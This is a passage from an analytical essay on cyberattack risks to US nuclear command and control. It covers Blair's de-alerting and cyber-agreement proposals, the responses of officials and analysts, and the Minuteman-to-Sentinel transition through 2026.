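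De-alerting limits the damage an intruder could do, though it does not secure any network. It works best against an unauthorized launch. If a crew has physically disconnected the circuit, no message, real or forged, can fire the missile. De-alerting also helps against a false warning, because the president cannot launch within minutes and the error has time to become obvious. It helps least with a blocked launch, since it repairs no broken link and adds work that people must finish before a missile can fire. But a 45-minute outage like the one in Wyoming would matter much less if a launch took a day anyway.

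American de-alerting would also leave Russia's missiles as they are. Blair and colleagues estimated that a Russian president has two to four minutes to decide after ground radars detect an attack. They argued that the United States could ease this pressure by keeping fewer than about 270 warheads on alert, the number they said posed a sudden first-strike threat to Russia. This might work if Russian leaders believed the change was real. Deaile and Mauroni thought verification would be impossible because no country would let inspectors into its launch centers or missile submarines.

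In a 2015 statement, the State Department defended the existing posture partly on the ground that American missiles are aimed at the open ocean, so one launched by accident would not hit another country. Blair had dismissed this measure as "little more than public relations", since crews can switch to wartime targets almost instantly. Both points are fair, but they concern different dangers. Ocean targeting would help if a missile fired through a malfunction, but not if an intruder sent a complete launch command that included a target.

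The Pentagon's main objection was that de-alerting could make a crisis worse. Each side might rush to put its weapons back on alert, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. Blair and colleagues replied that being first would gain nothing as long as both sides had weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, even a day or more later. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council called the objection a "straw man" in a report summarized in FAS's *New Report*, because existing plans already have forces raise their alert levels in a crisis.

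Blair's reply is persuasive if both governments are sure they could retaliate. But he had argued for decades that the American command system might not survive an attack, and a president who shared that fear would not feel safe waiting a day. De-alerting is therefore another remedy that depends on better communications. Blair wanted both, but the 2018 report does not make de-alerting conditional on better communications.

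Deaile and Mauroni made a different case for keeping missiles on alert. They wrote that an enemy would need more than 500 weapons to destroy the silos and launch centers, but only a few to destroy the bomber and submarine bases. This is a serious argument against retiring the silo missiles, but a weaker one for keeping them ready to fire within minutes, because an enemy would have to target a missile in its silo whether or not it was on alert. They also gave little weight to submarines already at sea, where Blair's plan would normally keep three of its five submarines.

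They also argued that a president can always wait for clearer evidence and so does not have to decide within minutes. If that is true, the country would lose little by giving up the ability to launch so fast. Supporters of alert could answer that the possibility of a fast launch deters an enemy even if no president would launch that fast, but the same possibility makes a false warning dangerous.

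### The reddest line

Blair's most ambitious proposal in the op-ed was an agreement with rival countries on limits to cyberwarfare. "The reddest line should put nuclear networks off limits to cyberintrusion," he wrote. He worried about accidents as well as attacks, since an intruder might unintentionally weaken another country's safeguards against unauthorized launch.

The 2018 report is hard to reconcile with this. Blair and colleagues described cyberweapons as "an effective alternative to nuclear weapons" for disrupting an enemy's infrastructure and its command, control and communications facilities early in a war. They estimated that conventional weapons and cyberattacks could destroy or disable 30 to 50 percent of the targets, and their plan relied on this when it set the number of submarines, assuming that these forces would cover 30 percent. Conventional weapons would cover most of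 these targets, but cyberattacks would make "a significant contribution".

One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish nuclear networks from other command networks. The 2018 plan did not target opposing nuclear forces, so cyberattacks could in principle avoid the systems that control those forces. In practice the networks overlap, because the leaders and communications on the target list would also control a nuclear force. According to the report, nuclear strikes on its Russian targets would threaten to paralyze the Russian military.

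Another way is to apply the red line only in peacetime, but cyberattacks usually need preparation. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* says that cyberattacks meant to disable missiles before launch would probably require earlier infiltration of the enemy's networks. A country that wanted this option in wartime would have to break into the networks in peacetime, when Blair's rule would forbid it. If the other side found the intrusion, it might not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

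Blair and his coauthors acknowledged in a footnote that the United States poses the same threats, including cyberwarfare, to its adversaries' command systems. An agreement on nuclear networks would therefore have restricted American plans as well as Russian and Chinese ones, and possibly some of the cyber options that the 2018 report proposed giving the president.

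## How officials and analysts have answered (2017 to 2026)

Officials do not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal of Blair's op-ed. The Air Force had answered his earlier claim about the eight zeros at length, in a document prepared for Congress that Blair replied to in 2015. The closest equivalent for the op-ed was a denial that Morris, by then retired, gave VICE News a month later. The lack of an official rebuttal is weak evidence for or against Blair's claims, because Red Domino was secret and nobody in government could have argued in detail about internet connections at the silos without disclosing part of it.

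Disarmament campaigners welcomed the op-ed. Krieger (2017), president of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, wrote that hackers would succeed "sooner or later" if countries stayed on their present path, and he called cyberwarfare one of the best arguments for abolishing nuclear weapons. He offered no new evidence about the networks. His argument also depends on the yearly chance of a successful attack never falling close to zero, which defenders of the system dispute.

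Later writers sometimes made Blair's claims look better supported than they were. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a 2018 paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Unal and Lewis wrote that "a report issued by the Obama administration" had revealed the silos' internet connections. Their footnote leads only to Blair's op-ed, so they add no independent support. They also mention, without a source, a Navy rule that submarines must surface to validate an unexpected launch order. The rule resembles Blair's story about the second source and may come from him.

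### The defense of old equipment

Officials discussing cybersecurity in general often said that the arsenal was safe because it was old. According to Borja, generals responsible for the arsenal repeatedly said that nobody can hack a floppy disk and that the systems lack modern connections. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the arsenal still used 8-inch floppy disks and information technology more than fifty years old. The Pentagon planned to replace that system by the end of fiscal 2017.

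Borja agrees that floppy disks make an attack harder. They hold little data, so a malicious program has to be small and is harder to hide. Computers also do not automatically run programs from them, as they may from a USB drive. But she thinks an attacker can overcome these obstacles. Criminals distributed the first ransomware, a program that extorts money from a computer's owner, on floppy disks in 1989, and a typical virus would still fit on one.

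Her better evidence comes from military testers, who examined systems that had been in service for decades and that many people believed were safe from modern attacks. They found later updates, outside the original design and security plan, that "could provide avenues for a cyber-attack." An old system may therefore have new parts that nobody considered when judging it safe. The testers' reports contain little about nuclear systems in particular, so the finding is a reason to inspect those systems but doesn't prove they are flawed.

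The argument that isolated computers are safe has similar limits, as Stuxnet and the 2008 Pentagon worm had shown. Borja adds that researchers have made isolated computers leak data through the sound of their cooling fans. This method works only on a computer that is already infected, and it only gets information out, so it is a reason to worry about spying but would not help anyone send a launch order.

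Some senior officers were less confident than those who make the floppy-disk argument. In 2013 the head of Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command and control (Lindsay 2019, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). Two years later his successor, Admiral Cecil Haney, told Congress that the command systems still did their job but that "risk to mission success is increasing" as they aged (quoted in Gartzke and Lindsay 2016, *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*). Haney was speaking about reliability in general, but he plainly did not see the systems' age as protection.

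The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 acknowledged that cyberweapons had created "new challenges and potential vulnerabilities" for nuclear command and control, but stated that the system "today remains assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, replied that this could only be true at one point in time. Their criticism is fair because both the networks and the methods of attack keep changing.

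### What the government's own reviewers found

In early 2017, shortly before the op-ed, the Defense Science Board called for the "immediate establishment of a program" to certify nuclear forces and their command systems against cyberattack. Borja quotes the board as counting supply chains, insiders and physical sabotage among the threats, along with remote attacks. The board also wanted a yearly assessment of whether the nuclear deterrent could withstand the most capable adversaries. It evidently still thought the existing checks were inadequate four years after its first report.

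Congress adopted part of this advice. According to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. Congress also asked for a plan for a program to improve the cybersecurity of nuclear and other strategic systems. A yearly assessment is more useful than a single study like Red Domino, because a system that passes one inspection may fail after its next update.

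The GAO's 2018 report on weapon systems sounds more alarming. Testers using "relatively simple tools and techniques" took control of systems and worked largely undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. The report named no systems. Borja writes that its authors later confirmed the study had included nuclear weapon systems. This does not mean that the testers took control of a nuclear one.

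Neither finding shows that an outsider could launch a missile. The board recommended inspections and did not describe a successful attack. The Pentagon testers whose results the GAO reviewed may have controlled computers that played no part in launching weapons. A Minuteman launch would also still require the codes and a valid launch command. But the GAO's finding makes it harder to assume that the military gets basic computer security right.

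### Which danger is most likely

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report drew on a study group of former officials, officers and experts that met in 2016 and 2017. Its members included General Cartwright, who had chaired Blair's commission, and Andrew Futter, whose book Blair cited. The group's broad agreement with Blair is therefore not fully independent.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer noted that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. They still answered "Absolutely" to their own question of whether hackers could cause a false warning during a crisis. They cited the faulty chip of 1980 and a 1983 incident in which the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles. They thought the most likely culprit would be a terrorist group or a third country. A hostile state would more probably disable the warning system to hide a real attack, because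 faking its own attack would invite retaliation for something it had not done.

They also thought a cyberattack could plausibly block a launch, writing that one "could have done the same" as the circuit card in Wyoming. They thought a forged launch order "less credible than other scenarios", though the risk might grow. They gave more attention to the possibility that a cyberattack on a base's security systems could help someone steal a weapon. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, someone cut the power to an air base that stored American nuclear weapons, and the authorities detained its Turkish commander.

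This ranking supports Blair's concern about corrupted warning data more than his story about the Maine transmitter, which involved a forged order.

Unal and Lewis shared most of these concerns and judged the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing", but admitted that the probabilities are hard to quantify. They also argued that intruders could undermine early warning without deceiving satellites and radars at the same time. If officers learned that someone had tampered with one of the systems, they might stop trusting the comparison between them. A president might then have no reliable way to confirm or dismiss an alarm.

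Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer drew their main examples from accidents, which show what can go wrong but not whether an intruder could cause it. Unal and Lewis relied more on deliberate intrusions, including breaches at American weapons makers and the reported hacking of German Patriot missiles in Turkey. These cases show that intruders can reach military suppliers and perhaps weapons, but not that they can reach a nuclear command system. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay accept that anything that can happen by accident is at least technically possible to cause deliberately, but add that an attacker would also have to gather intelligence, plan the operation, control its effects and avoid detection.

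In his 2019 paper, Lindsay wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access to a nuclear command system and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated." Almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target, sometimes with the help of human spies. He thought the defender might even have the advantage when the target is complex and valuable. His argument is a strong objection to the idea that a hacker could forge a complete launch order, which would require precise control. It is weaker against the possibility of disruption, since an intruder can break a link without understanding everything connected to it.

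Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, called the idea of permanently shutting down a rival's nuclear command system "fanciful", because governments have several overlapping systems and could improvise others. He thought an attacker could at best delay a launch. A delay would accomplish little by itself, as Gartzke and Lindsay also point out, but it could be very useful to a country about to attack its rival's missiles.

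### Secret access and misread intrusions

Gartzke and Lindsay think the greater danger is what rivals do not know about each other's weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on openness. A government can display its missiles without making them much less effective, because its enemies have no good defense against them. But if it reveals that it has broken into a rival's command network, the rival can fix the flaw that let it in.

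A country that has secretly gained the ability to block another's launch orders may take greater risks in a crisis because it believes it can limit retaliation. It cannot explain its confidence without losing the advantage, so the other country keeps making threats it believes it can carry out. Each side expects the other to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this more dangerous than an intrusion the victim discovers, since a government that knows its forces are weaker than it thought may compromise.

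Their argument does not require a hacker who can launch anything, and it applies even if the American system is very secure. They suggest that the systems of newer nuclear powers such as North Korea may be easier to penetrate. But a government that discovered an intrusion could be frightened into acting quickly, so it is far from certain that it would compromise, as they hope.

They also cite evidence that governments are willing to attack nuclear command systems. Documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained describe Canopy Wing, an American Cold War program to disrupt Soviet command. Its planned methods included using computer-simulated voices to replace genuine orders to aircraft and submarines with false ones. If the documents are authentic, American planners took forged orders seriously as a weapon long before Blair warned of them, though the documents do not show that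 the method would have worked.

Acton is more concerned about intrusions that governments misunderstand, such as spying that looks like preparation for an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) makes the same point about a possible crisis between China and the United States. Malware aimed at conventional forces might also spread into nuclear networks by accident, particularly where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and communication links.

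A government might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks. Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House, said officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Nothing terrible followed, but the case shows how easily officials in a crisis can settle on a suspect before investigators have finished.

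Acton adds that a government may suspect a cyberattack when there has been no intrusion. If equipment fails during a crisis, operators may prefer to blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible. The Wyoming outage happened in peacetime, so investigators had time to find the loose card. During a confrontation with Russia, the same outage could have looked like the start of an attack.

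Fear of hackers may also lead governments to weaken their own safeguards. Acton warns that a country might remove the electronic locks from its weapons because it thinks an enemy could use them to prevent a launch. It might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch if they lose contact with national leaders. Either step would strengthen positive control but weaken negative control, making an unauthorized launch more likely.

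Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their country's command systems are. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that the systems are isolated and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks", though they considered the radio links to satellites more vulnerable. Another prominent Russian scholar called cyberweapons probably the most dangerous of the new threats, because they might paralyze the whole command system. Acton, who cites both views, argues that leaders who believe they could lose their weapons may use them early, whether or not the belief is correct.

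### What became of Blair's remedies

Many of these analysts favored a milder version of de-alerting. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wanted the military to develop ways to give a president more time to decide, possibly including changes in alert status. Unal and Lewis also suggested allowing more time.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group debated "decide under attack", an option that would let a president who received a warning order retaliation to begin after a set delay, perhaps ten hours, and possibly only if the attack had been confirmed. Supporters said this would deter an enemy but leave time to cancel the order if the warning proved false. Critics feared that a president would give such an order too easily, that the military might fail to reverse it, or that news of it would leak and provoke an attack. Like Blair's de-alerting proposal, the option delays the launch, but it leaves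 the missiles ready to fire, so it would do less to stop an intruder who could imitate a launch command.

Congress returned to the model of the Kirkpatrick committee in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, which required the secretary of defense to arrange an independent "fail-safe" review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, command and control, and the warning systems. The review's mandate is much broader than Red Domino's. Officials do not appear to have published detailed findings from it.

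Blair's "reddest line", an agreement to keep hackers out of nuclear networks, has had many supporters, but Lindsay doubts that such agreements can work because cyber operations depend on deception. Governments would in effect be promising not to lie, and a dishonest government would readily make that promise.

Acton agrees that nobody could verify an agreement in the usual way, but he thinks countries might comply for fear of being caught and having their own networks penetrated in return. He cites the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that their countries would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency found less Chinese cyber activity than before the promise. This is modest support at best, because a country has far more reason to spy on an enemy's nuclear forces than on a private company.

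Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer saw another benefit in a promise by governments to stay out of nuclear networks. The victim of an intrusion could then more readily assume that a terrorist or criminal group was responsible. That assumption might calm a crisis, but it would also help a government that had broken its promise avoid blame.

Shared equipment is another obstacle, because many American satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Negotiators would therefore struggle to define which networks were off limits. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggested that countries could agree to separate the two, though this would take years. Acton proposed a smaller first step, in which governments would assure one another that only a president or prime minister could approve an operation against another country's nuclear networks.

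In 2023, American and Russian experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed that both countries refrain from cyber interference with nuclear weapons and their command systems. The experts could not commit their governments, and no nuclear-armed states appear to have made such an agreement. The United States has relied partly on threats instead. According to Acton, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review explicitly raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems. Such a threat may deter a deliberate attack, but it makes mistakes about an intruder's purpose or identity much more dangerous.

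### Minuteman in 2026

Blair proposed retiring Minuteman without a replacement. The Air Force is instead building a new missile called Sentinel, and problems with that program are keeping the old missiles in service longer. Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, and the Air Force had expected to retire it in 2036. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that officials are now considering whether to operate it through 2050.

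Officials told the GAO that the missile itself is performing well and that service until 2050 is feasible. They were less sure about the ground electronics, where parts such as resistors and capacitors might degrade unacceptably. Spare parts are also scarce, and the program would have to overhaul some subsystems.

These plans weaken the argument that old equipment is secure because of its age. Keeping the aging electronics may leave crews with more faults to distinguish from an attack, while replacing them will bring in new components through the supply chain that worried Blair. Replacement may still be the better choice, but the Air Force will then have to show that the new parts are secure instead of relying on the age of the old ones.

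In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's cost had risen beyond a legal limit. The Pentagon allowed the program to continue that July but withdrew an important development approval and ordered a restructuring. It now estimates the cost at more than $140 billion. In February 2026 the Air Force expected to field the missile in the early 2030s and to get a new decision on the approval by the end of the year, Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. A day later, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the GAO had found delays in Sentinel's software.

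By September the Air Force had begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman system, as Tolman (2026) reported in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren*. It had also assembled an inert Sentinel upright to prepare for the first flight tests in 2027, according to Stassis (2026) in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. In October, Hadley (2026) described plans that might require the Air Force to buy land in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Air Force will have to operate and protect both systems at once during the changeover.

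The communications are changing too. In 2018 the Navy and the Air Force were each spending about $500 million to improve strategic command and control, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, and cybersecurity was a stated priority of several of the programs.

Future missiles will probably be less isolated than Minuteman. Before a study planned for 2017, Werner Dahm, the chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, said they would have "some level of connectivity to the rest of the warfighting system". He added that the Air Force would not design such a system without ideas for keeping it safe. The USNI Blog quoted him with alarm and called for the board's work to stop. A connection can be useful, for example by revealing faults sooner, but each one also gives an intruder another possible way in.

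Borja argues that engineers should deal with such risks during design, because security flaws cost more to fix later and sometimes can't be removed. In 2025 the Air Force had still not settled the design of Sentinel's launch facilities. The delays have given the Air Force more time to build in protection, but they have also left the country dependent on Minuteman for longer.
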